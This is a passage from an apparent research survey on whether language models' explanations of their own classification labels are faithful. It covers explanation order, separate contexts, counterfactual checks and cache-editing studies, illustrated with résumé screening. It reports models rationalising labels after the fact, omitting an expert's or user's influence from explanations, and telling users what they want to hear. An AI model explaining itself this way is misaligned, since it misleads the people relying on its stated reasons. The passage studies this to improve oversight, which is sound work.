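| GPT-4o | 27.4 / 22.8 | 8.1 / 24.8 | 38% / 32% | 22% / 36% |
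| GPT-4-turbo | 17.8 / 24.4 | −1.6 / 24.6 | 53% / 43% | 24% / 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 / 12.2 | 7.8 / 18.6 | 30% / 27% | 29% / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.8 / 28.8 | 12.7 / 22.1 | 40% / 48% | 29% / 30% |

Mehrazar and colleagues conclude that explanations were mostly more faithful when the label came first. That order did better for every model in both tests that kept only the five words. In the first column, the opposite order did better for three of the four models, but only for DeepSeek-V3 before the researchers rescaled each model and order separately. This separate rescaling makes small differences in confidence hard to interpret.

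Another problem is that the explanation-first prompt asked the model to list the words "that contributed to this classification" before it had made one. The paper's sample interaction also shows the original label and both later tests in a single sequence. If these were all in the same context, the first label could have influenced the later ones.

Label-first explanations may also score better on these tests for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Once a model has written "fear", it can pick out words that usually express fear, and those words will tend to produce the same label again. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) provides some support for this. Four models labelled film reviews and news articles about forced labour, then picked out the words that supported their correct labels. Masking these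 words affected the label's probability about as much as masking words chosen by a method that traces the output back through the network. Masking words chosen by people had about the same effect, even though those people knew nothing about the models' computation, so knowledge of the task can be enough for a good score.

Both word-removal studies tested lists of words, not explanations in sentences. For prose explanations, Chen, Zhong and colleagues found no clear difference in how well people could predict a model's other answers, whether the explanation came before or after the label.

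### Explaining a label the model is given

If a model can write an equally good explanation for any label, a good explanation written after the label is little evidence of why the model chose it. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 cited a hotel review's very positive language to explain both the label "truthful" and the label "deceptive". Each explanation seems reasonable alone, but neither gives a reason to prefer one label to the other.

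To measure this, Zhao and Daumé calculate how much an explanation $e$ shifts the model towards its label $a$ and away from the opposite label $\neg a$, given the review $q$:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{P(a \mid q, e)}{P(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(\neg a \mid q)}$$

Zhao and Daumé trained three open models to detect fake hotel and product reviews, then had each model explain its own labels. They scored each explanation, with a positive score meaning that it strengthens the case for the label. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations had negative scores, depending on the model. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent and therefore unfaithful.

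A negative score can also occur when nothing is wrong with the explanation. Suppose the model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.98 from the review alone and 0.90 after reading the explanation. The score is about −1.7, although the model still strongly favours "deceptive". The researchers had trained the models to label reviews without accompanying analysis, so the unfamiliar text might have reduced their confidence regardless of its content. The score is more useful for comparing explanations of the same label. When the researchers trained the models to prefer higher-scoring explanations, other models that learned from these explanations improved by 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points at predicting the original models' labels.

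Models can also argue both sides on request. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and other models wrote arguments for and against the same answers to questions about social situations. The arguments influenced how plausible both people and language models found the answers. An employer persuaded by a model's explanation of a rejection might also have been persuaded by an explanation of the opposite label.

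Explaining an assigned label differs somewhat from explaining one's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes a model that could see an earlier answer when it answered a question again. The model tended to keep its own answer, but was much less likely to keep one that the researchers attributed to another model. A model may therefore defend a label more strongly when it predicts the label and then explains it than in experiments that attribute the label to someone else.

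### Reasoning backwards from a known answer

Developers sometimes give a model a question and its answer and ask for the reasoning that connects them, so that they can train other models on the result. The text then looks like explain-then-predict, although the writer knew the answer from the start. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the answer shapes such reasoning. They used open-ended requests to a chatbot, not classification, and three measures:

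- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, excluding words from the question.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of the reasoning.
- *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the answer becomes to predict from the question once the model has the reasoning.

If $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (a measure of uncertainty), $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning, trajectory anchoring is

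$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning before token $t$. The researchers rescaled all three measures for comparison:

| Instruction to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do the same, but hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
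| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but made the choice of each token depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear more when they try not to. That explanation is speculative, since the measure detects the answer's influence but not how it arises.

The proposed remedy has the model first write an outline of steps such as "plan", "retrieve" and "infer", without specific results, and then fill it in. All three measures of anchoring fell, but the answer remained visible throughout, so its influence didn't disappear. Even with less anchoring, the reasoning isn't a faithful account of where the answer came from, because another model had produced the answer. Someone who reads only the finished text can't tell that the answer came first, because the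 reasoning appears above it.

### When asking for an explanation changes the label

Another problem with comparing the orders is that asking for an explanation can change the label being explained. When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the label alone, it was right on 92 of the 100 sentences. When it also had to score every word, it was right on 85 with the scores before the label and 88 with the scores after. When it had to list only the most important words, its accuracy was 80% with the list first and 83% with the label first.

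When the label came first, the word scores could not have affected it, so the drop in accuracy from 92% to 88% must come from the different prompt. The prompt changed the labels of at least four sentences. The number could be higher, because changes from wrong to right would cancel changes from right to wrong. For the same reason, equal accuracy doesn't show that the labels stayed the same.

The form of the explanation matters as well. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, gave four models a few labelled pictures, such as flowers or dog breeds, and asked them to label a new one. The models wrote any explanation before the label, in one of four increasingly formal styles:

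| Explanation requested | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% |
| Plain language | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| List of visible features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Formal logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% |

Average accuracy fell from 93.8% without an explanation to 90.1% with one in formal logic, mostly because Qwen3 VL 8B did worse. Plain-language explanations lowered average accuracy very little, and two of the models did slightly better with them. The researchers conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but the results are better evidence that an unfamiliar format can disrupt a smaller model than that explanations in general make labels less accurate.

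A researcher can keep a request for an explanation from affecting the label by asking for the label alone and requesting the explanation in a later message, as Brandl and Eberle did. This works only if the first message doesn't mention the explanation. Mehrazar and colleagues also used separate messages, but they had already told the model in their opening instructions that it would have to list influential words.

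### What the order settles

Putting the explanation first allows it to influence the label but doesn't guarantee that it will, and neither order ensures that the explanation is accurate.

An employer can check whether the prompt affects the label by running each résumé several times with each of three prompts. One asks for the label alone, one asks for the label and then an explanation, and one asks for the explanation first. If a résumé gets "no" almost every time, the explanations are at least about a label that doesn't depend on the prompt. If it gets "no" from one prompt and "yes" from another, an explanation from the first can't account for the label from the second.

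## Producing the explanation and the label in separate contexts

Changing the order still leaves the label and the explanation in one context. With separate contexts, a researcher can control what passes between them. There are four main designs:

| Design | What the explainer sees | What the model choosing the label sees | Influence it blocks | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind explanation | The input | The input | The label can't shape the explanation, and the explanation can't shape the label | The explainer can settle on a label of its own while reading, then defend it |
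| Explanation of a given label | The input and the label | The input | Neither the explanation nor the request for one can change the label | The label can shape the explanation |
| Prediction from the explanation alone | The input | The explanation | The input can't affect the label except through the explanation | A bias in the explainer can pass into the explanation and on to the label |
| Isolated subquestions | One subquestion at a time | The input and all the subanswers | The rest of the input can't shape a subanswer | The input affects which subquestions the model asks, and can still affect the label directly |

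### What separation prevents

A model that has already written "no" can generate reasons to fit that answer, as GPT-4 did when it used a hotel review's positive language to support two opposite labels. A model that writes the explanation without seeing the label can't tailor it to that label, but it may still favour one. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a network that has to explain before any label exists must first predict one implicitly.

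Blind explanations are most informative when the decision is close. Suppose the model labels a borderline résumé "no" in 60% of conversations and "yes" in 40%, and that blind explanations support "no" and "yes" in the same proportions. The explanation will then contradict the label in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases. An employer who sees the disagreement learns that the decision could have gone either way, which a confident explanation written in the same context as the label would hide.

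Predicting from the explanation alone gives a stronger guarantee, because a model that never sees the résumé has to use the assessment. But it may copy a verdict from the assessment and ignore the stated reasons. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the first model produced the assessment, so the biased screener's assessment could still pass on the effect of the women's chess club without mentioning the club. To prevent this, the employer would have to remove the word "women's" before the first model reads the résumé.

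Asking a model to explain a given label in a new conversation constrains the explanation less, because the prompt includes the label to be justified. The advantage is that the label itself comes from a prompt that never mentions explanations.

### What a new conversation loses

The main argument against separation is that a new conversation lacks the activations the model computed while deciding. How much this matters depends on whether the model could use those activations in the original conversation.

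One writer on an online forum argued that a chatbot's explanation could match its earlier reasoning only by coincidence, because its only memory is the text of the conversation. A reader objected that when someone adds a question, the network processes the earlier text again and could reconstruct its earlier "thoughts". Another participant thought this very unlikely because the tokens would have different positions, later text would change how the model interpreted earlier text, and too few layers would remain to use the results.

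In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) takes a similar view to the original writer. He argues that producing an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", which can't reflect the earlier execution if the model has no information about it. He says this is true whether the user asks for the answer and explanation in one prompt or two. He proposes calling such explanations "exoplanations", and suggests that chatbots should say they can't explain their own behaviour before offering arguments for and against an answer.

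The way these models store their computation answers part of the dispute. At each layer, the network keeps two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens can draw on. Together these make up the key-value cache. Models of this kind read from left to right, so the cached state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ depends only on the text up to that token:

$$s_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

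Adding a question at the end doesn't change the earlier tokens' positions or states. Even if the software discards the cache between messages, it can rebuild the same states from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. The reader's objection was right about this. The point about layers is stronger. A later token can draw on an earlier token's state only at the same layer, so if the network works out a reason in its last few layers, it has few layers left to put that reason into words. Atkinson and colleagues found that models reported their preferences better when training changed only earlier layers, which fits this account.

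In a new conversation, the model loses these states only where the text differs. If the whole original conversation is pasted in, the model recomputes the same states, but then the contexts are no longer separate. A model asked to explain the decision from a résumé and the sentence "This application was rejected" computes new states, which may or may not resemble the old ones.

### Whether explanations use the earlier computation

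*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a model draws on cached states when it reports where an answer came from. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were given a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then said whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. For example, a model given the document "The capital of France is Paris" answers "Paris" and attributes the answer to the document. If the document is instead a sentence about snow, the model still answers "Paris" but attributes the answer to its own knowledge.

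The researchers edited the cache after the models answered and before asking them about the answer's source. Deleting the document's cached states, or replacing them with those of another document, never changed the report, although the models could quote the replacement. The researchers then copied in the cached states of the question and answer from a run with an identical question and answer but a different document. This changed the report every time to match the other run. The reports evidently depended on states left over from answering, not on a new check of the document.

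These states also seem connected to how the model answers. When the researchers steered two of the models along the relevant directions as they answered, between 51% and 85% of answers switched from one source to the other, even though the instructions favoured the original source. Afendulev and colleagues caution that the states may record that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The models also had to choose between only two words in their reports, which is much easier than explaining a rejection. The experiment doesn't show that a new conversation would do worse, because a model given the same document and question there would compute the same kind of states as it read them.

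*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. The models it studied read a policy and a field, such as an order's status, that together determined the correct action. They stored the conclusion in the cached states of later tokens while still reading the prompt. The field itself contributed less than 1% of the direct effect on the decision. A model given the same policy and order in a second conversation would probably store a similar conclusion.

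More information is lost when a new context receives only a summary. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a model that compresses blocks of its reasoning into short texts. The model solved 66.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it kept the cached states of those texts, but 50.8% when the software recomputed the states from the texts without the original reasoning. The original cached states therefore carried information that the texts did not. An assessment of a job applicant could lose information in the same way, although classification usually depends less on intermediate results.

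A model with access to its earlier states may not report what is in them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's cached states for an earlier message, without changing the message's text, and asked the model whether anyone had done so. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had added nothing. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Yet the same document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Both models contained the information, but whether they reported it depended heavily on the prompt.

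Ordinary explanations can fail to mention a cause even when the whole decision is still in the context. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told models that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer, which made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models explained their choices in the next turn. Three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The explanations had a 48-token limit, but very few were about to mention the expert when they stopped.

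Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the explanations used the expert's influence without naming it. One test copied activations from the decision into the explanation. This shifted the model's output by 0.194 when the activations came from a prompt with the original expert opinion, and by 0.189 when they came from a prompt in which the expert named a different option. Almost all of the shift therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named. One small model passed a stricter test on one measure, but unequal edits made the result hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes that reuse of the deciding computation is "not established", though it may still happen in some way these tests missed.

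Without the earlier states, an explanation amounts to a forecast, in which the model reads the résumé and the label and writes why it would probably have given that label. The forecast may still be good, because the model has the same parameters in both conversations. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported their preferences fairly accurately in contexts that contained none of their choices. Li and colleagues found that a model needed fewer training examples to learn to describe its own activations than a different model needed to learn to describe them. But a model may not try to forecast its own behaviour at all. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models asked how an input would have to change to get a different label did not predict their own answers unprompted, and that prompting them to do so didn't significantly help. The forecast may also draw mostly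 on general knowledge about the task, since Mayne and colleagues found that another model's explanation helped observers almost as much as the model's own.

### Choosing the label from the explanation alone

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared separated and joint designs using T5-Base, a network with 220 million parameters. In the separated design, one network wrote an explanation from the input, and a second network chose the label from that explanation. For common-sense questions, the second network also saw the answer options but not the question. In the joint design, a single network wrote the label and then an explanation.

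To compare the explanations, the researchers trained a network to predict the correct label from explanations written by people, then gave it explanations from each source. For the first row of the table, they trained another network that also saw the input:

| Explanations given to the predictor | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three options | CoS-E, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, plus the input | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |
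| Written by people | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Written by the joint model | 90.5% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| Written by the pipeline's first network | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |

Hiding the input lowered the score by up to 12 points even with human explanations. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Without the question, a predictor has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The drop was only one point on e-SNLI, whose annotators had instructions to write explanations that made sense on their own.

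Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that pipelines suit such reasoning tasks poorly. That is true of accuracy with these small networks, but a less accurate pipeline isn't less faithful, because its label still depends on its explanation. The joint model's better scores aren't evidence of faithfulness either, because it wrote its explanations after the label and so had more opportunity to reveal the label in them. A current language model could also write a much fuller assessment than T5-Base, though an assessment that copied the entire résumé would explain nothing, despite losing no information.

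Other researchers have tried to make the predictor use the explanation while still giving it the input. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, Latcinnik and Berant limited the predictor's complexity to make it more likely to rely on the explanation. Kumar and Talukdar had a model write an explanation for every possible label before a predictor chose among the labels. But a predictor that still receives the input may choose a label for reasons that appear in none of the explanations.

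Wiegreffe and colleagues also ran two tests on the joint model to see whether its labels and explanations were at least connected. In one, they added random noise to the numbers representing the input words. If separate mechanisms produced the two outputs, one might deteriorate while the other stayed stable. On the three-option questions, both stayed stable until the noise variance reached about 15, and both had deteriorated badly by 20. In the other test, they masked the words that most influenced the label, up to 30% of the input, and retrained the model. This harmed the explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that most influenced the explanation likewise harmed the labels.

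The joint model passed both tests on all three datasets. The researchers call this a necessary sanity check, and passing it does not show that the network computed the answer and the explanation together. Enough noise would ruin any two outputs that depend on the same input. Words like "hamburger" and "friends" would matter to almost any sensible answer or explanation, even if the network computed the two separately.

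### Splitting the reasoning into isolated subquestions

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, divided the reasoning itself between contexts. They compared three methods, using an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3:

- *Ordinary chain of thought.* The model reasons step by step and then answers, all in one context.
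- *Decomposition in one context.* The model writes a subquestion, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question.
- *Factored decomposition.* The model writes a list of subquestions, and a new context answers each one without seeing the original question. The model uses the answers to revise the list, and repeats the process until it has enough information. A final prompt then presents the original question with all the subquestions and subanswers.

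For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model dates The Shins to 1996 in one context and Paramore to 2004 in another. The final step compares the two years.

The researchers took 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain yes-or-no questions that require several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. They truncated the reasoning and inserted mistakes, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. They also tried to bias the model, either by making A the correct option in every worked example or by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The last two rows give the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

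| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means more reliance on the text) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Effect of worked examples that are always A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Effect of a wrong suggestion from the user | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

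Factored decomposition did best on every measure except accuracy, where it scored 4.2 points lower than ordinary chain of thought. On average, it was more accurate than answering from worked examples without reasoning, which scored 79.7%. But on OpenBookQA it scored 85.7%, lower than the 88.0% for worked examples without reasoning. Splitting up the reasoning may do more harm than good on questions that a model can answer immediately. Some errors arose because a subquestion made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes kept asking it anyway.

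The measures give conflicting results for decomposition in one context. Inserted mistakes changed its answers three times as often as they changed those of ordinary chain of thought. Truncation had about the same effect on both, and a wrong suggestion harmed decomposition more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank decomposition as more faithful overall because they average the rescaled measures, but they don't say how much each one should count. Someone worried mainly about users influencing the model would rank it last because of its result on the wrong-suggestion measure.

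Even with factored decomposition, many answers didn't depend on the reasoning. The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted reasoning samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only a third of the answers changed. The final step still includes the original question, so the model can answer it without using the subanswers.

When prompts were biased, a wrong suggestion had less effect because most of the contexts did not include it. This makes the answers more reliable, but it does not necessarily make the explanations more accurate, since there is no influence to disclose when a suggestion doesn't affect the answer. The suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, and the researchers never saw the model mention it.

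The researchers recognise this problem in another experiment, where users described their opinions before asking a related question. A model unaffected by these opinions would disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with ordinary chain of thought. But it often reasoned openly about what the user would want to hear, and the isolated contexts probably did better only because the subquestions left out the user's views. The researchers therefore don't treat this result as evidence of greater faithfulness.

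These figures come from one 2023 model. Current reasoning models often correct errors in their reasoning, so their results for inserted mistakes could differ considerably.

The résumé screener could answer "Does a biology degree normally include programming?" in a fresh context that contains nothing about the applicant's name or hobbies, so "women's chess club" couldn't influence that answer. It could still influence which questions the screener asks. It could also influence the final decision, unless the employer leaves the résumé out of the last step as well.

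### Reusing explanations in new prompts

A new context can also include explanations as part of worked examples. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave four models prompts containing six inputs with labels and explanations, then asked them to label new inputs. Five of the datasets resembled classification, and the sixth contained mathematics problems. Averaged over the models, adding a model's own explanations raised accuracy on two of those five datasets and lowered it on three. Adding explanations written by GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy on four of the five.

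The researchers also tested whether more faithful explanations made better examples. They scored the faithfulness of each model's own explanations in two ways. One score combined several checks. For the other, they edited an explanation to support a different label and tested whether the model, in a separate session, changed its answer to match. With either score, choosing the most faithful explanations raised average accuracy by about 1 point compared with choosing at random. Choosing the least faithful ones lowered it by 3.5 points with one score and 4.1 with the other.

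Most of the 4.1-point loss comes from the mathematics problems. On the five classification datasets, the published averages imply that the explanations with the lowest scores on the editing test improved accuracy by 2.8 points over random ones, while those with the highest scores improved it by 1.1. The two scores also conflicted for roughly half of the explanations. These results give little evidence that faithfulness makes an explanation more useful for classification.

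The study is also a poor test of that question because the researchers used inputs that the model had originally mislabeled and had it write new explanations for the correct labels. These explanations couldn't describe how the model had reached its original labels. The scores are better understood as measuring how well an explanation fits or influences an answer, which an explanation can do without being true of the model that wrote it.

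### Does a faithful explanation require separation?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that faithful explanations require separating the decision from the writing of the explanation, because a prompt that asks for both may change the decision. That concern is justified, but requesting the explanation in a later message addresses it without separate contexts. The model then keeps the cached states from its decision.

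They also argue, citing Sarkar, that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. The experiments with cached states show that this claim is too strong, at least for simple reports about where an answer came from. If it were true, separating the explanation from the label wouldn't help, since a new conversation can't give the model access it lacked in the original one. Separation would only make clear that the explanation is a forecast, which could be accurate or inaccurate.

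Predicting the label from the explanation alone poses a different problem for Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim, because it separates the contexts completely yet makes the decision depend on the explanation as much as possible. Separation in their sense suits an explanation that describes a decision made without using the explanation, but it would defeat the purpose of one that is supposed to determine the label.

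An employer needs to know whether the explanation is for a decision by an existing screener or by a new pipeline. If an existing screener has rejected an applicant, a new pipeline that writes an assessment and then labels that assessment can't explain the rejection, because it is a different classifier and might have accepted the same person.

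## Testing an explanation in a new context

Suppose a language model screening résumés rejects an applicant and gives "no computer science degree" as the reason. The employer can test this explanation by changing the degree on the résumé to computer science and asking the model to classify it again. If the employer asks in the same conversation, the model's context still includes its explanation, and perhaps also a request to edit the résumé so that the answer would be "yes". The model may answer "yes" because the earlier text suggests that answer, even if it would have answered "no" given only the edited résumé. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier text, much as factored decomposition kept a user's wrong suggestion out of most of the subanswers.

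### The two-session check

Madsen and colleagues introduced this check for the explanations language models write about their own labels. In the first session, the model labels an input and explains the label. In the second, it receives only the same classification prompt with an altered version of the input.

They applied the check to three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What the model does in the first session | What the second session should return |
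|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Edits the text so that it would get the opposite label | The opposite label |
| Important words | Lists the words without which nobody could determine the label | "Unknown", once the researchers have blanked out those words |
| Redaction | Blanks out the important words itself | "Unknown" |

The classification prompt warned that words might be missing and allowed the answer "unknown", so a model that couldn't tell didn't have to guess.

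The researchers tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on film reviews, two sets of reading questions, and pairs of texts where the first may entail the second. No kind of explanation was reliable for every model and task. The largest Llama 2 wrote good counterfactuals only for film reviews, while its lists of important words passed only for the entailment task and the simpler reading questions. For film reviews, the best explanations were counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon. Neither Falcon model wrote good counterfactuals for any task.

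For the largest Llama 2, it made little difference whether the prompt asked what "you" would answer, what a human would answer, or what the sentiment was. Asking about "you" might have helped if the model had been using knowledge of itself. But the lack of a difference is weak evidence either way, because the model may have treated all three wordings as the same request.

Madsen and colleagues say that we learn less from a failed check than from a passed one, because another prompt might have produced a better explanation. This is true if we want to know what the model is capable of, but a user who receives only one explanation still has a false one if it fails the check.

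They also discarded every input that the model had labelled incorrectly. Their prompts asked for the opposite of the correct label, so a model that had mistaken a positive review for a negative one could have returned the review unchanged and passed. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues object in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) that discarding these inputs can remove more than half of a dataset. It also removes the cases where an explanation would be most useful to someone looking for errors. Later studies avoid the problem by asking for a label other than the one the model gave.

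### Validity with and without the earlier conversation

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the earlier conversation affects the result. They had models label an input, edit it to get a specified target label, and then label the edited version. They ran the last step both with and without the first two steps in the model's context.

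Let $x'_i$ be the $i$-th edited input, $y'_i$ its target label and $h_i$ the earlier conversation, which contains the original input, its label and the request for an edit. If $f$ gives the model's label and $n$ is the number of edited inputs, the two kinds of validity are

$$\mathrm{Val} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) = y'_i\big], \qquad \mathrm{Val}_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i \mid h_i) = y'_i\big]$$

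The edited inputs are identical in both formulas, so any difference comes from the conversation.

The table gives results for two datasets, with a prompt that didn't limit the size of the edits. One contains hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. In the other, the model predicts from census information whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to 0, so that it always picked the most probable token.

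| Model | Decisions, without conversation | Decisions, with conversation | Income, without conversation | Income, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 9% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 73% | 68% | 99% |
| Mistral 24B | 84% | 90% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

(A smaller Gemma model seldom produced a usable edit for either dataset.)

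Testing explanations in the original conversation can overstate or understate how valid they are in a new one. On income, almost all of Mistral 24B's explanations passed in the original conversation, but nearly half failed in a new one. On the hypothetical decisions, validity for Llama 3.3 70B was 77% with the conversation and 90% without it, so some edits that failed in the conversation got the target label when the model saw them on their own.

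A rise in validity isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the conversation contains the target label and the model may simply repeat it. Nor does a fall show that the explanations are unfaithful. The conversation also contains the original label, and models tend to keep an answer they can see they have already given. The model might also compare the edited text with the original and treat the change as too small to matter. In both cases, the label is a response to the edited input plus a history, whereas the explanation was about the edited input. An applicant who earns the missing degree and applies again will presumably be assessed without the old conversation in view. (An employer who screens many résumés in one long conversation has a different problem, because earlier verdicts may affect later ones.)

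Mathematics problems make the influence of the conversation easier to see. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new context, it answered 26. Neither the correct answer nor the model's own answer was 25.

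For most models, validity on these problems was below 10% without the conversation and much higher with it. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues interpret this as a flaw in the models' reasoning, because the conversation should be irrelevant to the solution. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it includes the number that the user hopes to see, so the results could reflect a tendency to give that number as much as a failure to calculate.

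On both the decision and income datasets, the larger Llama and Gemma models produced more valid edits than the smaller ones. Only the Mistral results fit the paper's statement that smaller models tended to produce more. These figures come from the February 2025 version. The version that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues published at a conference that November keeps the main conclusion, that models' labels often disagree with their own counterfactuals.

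### Large edits pass and small edits fail

A useful counterfactual alters little more than it must to change the answer. If the screener rewrites the biologist's résumé as that of a computer science professor with 20 years at a software company, the new résumé will probably get "yes", which would make the counterfactual valid. But almost any screener would accept that résumé, so the edit reveals very little about why this one rejected the original.

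Most text can be edited in too many ways for anyone to find the smallest edit that would change its label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this problem by using three small artificial datasets, each containing every permitted combination of two to four features. One describes people by age and education, and the model must judge whether they earn more than $50,000. The others concern house prices and heart disease. Each dataset has between 1,600 and 1,936 descriptions, few enough for the researchers to get the model's label for every one. They then knew exactly where the model's decision boundary lay, which is the line between descriptions that get one label and those that get the other.

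They measured distance by averaging the differences between two descriptions across the features, with each difference rescaled so that the largest possible distance is 1. If $z$ is the original description, $z'$ the model's edited version and $z^*$ the nearest description with the other label, the excess distance is

$$\mathrm{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

Suppose a 40-year-old gets the label "no" and the nearest description labeled "yes" is a 44-year-old with the same education. If the model changes the age to 60, it overshoots by 16 years. Ages in the dataset range from 17 to 96, a span of 79 years. The excess distance is 16/79, divided by 2 because age is one of two features, or about 0.10.

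Seven models labelled the descriptions and edited them, and the researchers checked each edit in a new context. When the prompt asked only for a change that would alter the label, the edits were nearly always valid. On all three datasets, 100% of the edits by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 were valid. But they were larger than necessary, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time.

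When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the edits became too small. Average validity on the income task fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. For o3 it fell to about 40%, although its valid edits overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Across all models and datasets, the edits exactly matched a smallest valid change in 2.9% of cases with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second. An exact match is a very strict standard, and an applicant might prefer advice with some margin for error. The fall in validity is more serious, because each invalid edit is a false claim about what the model would do.

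Even if an explanation is accurate, its edit might be invalid because the model's decision boundary moves. A model could correctly predict that a 44-year-old would get "yes" and then answer "no" because of a small change in wording or a randomly sampled token. To test this, the researchers had o3 write 50 versions of the income prompt and collected labels from Llama 3.3 70B with random sampling turned on. The labels varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed with all 50 versions. For this model and dataset, an unstable boundary could therefore explain at most 8.6% of the failures.

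Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures either. The researchers asked the models which of four houses was closest to a given one. Models without special training in reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time. The reasoning model o3 was right every time but still couldn't produce edits that were both small and valid. The models seem not to predict their own labels. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model calculated distances correctly but often wrote about the classifier as a separate system it couldn't check. Instructing it to predict its own labels raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

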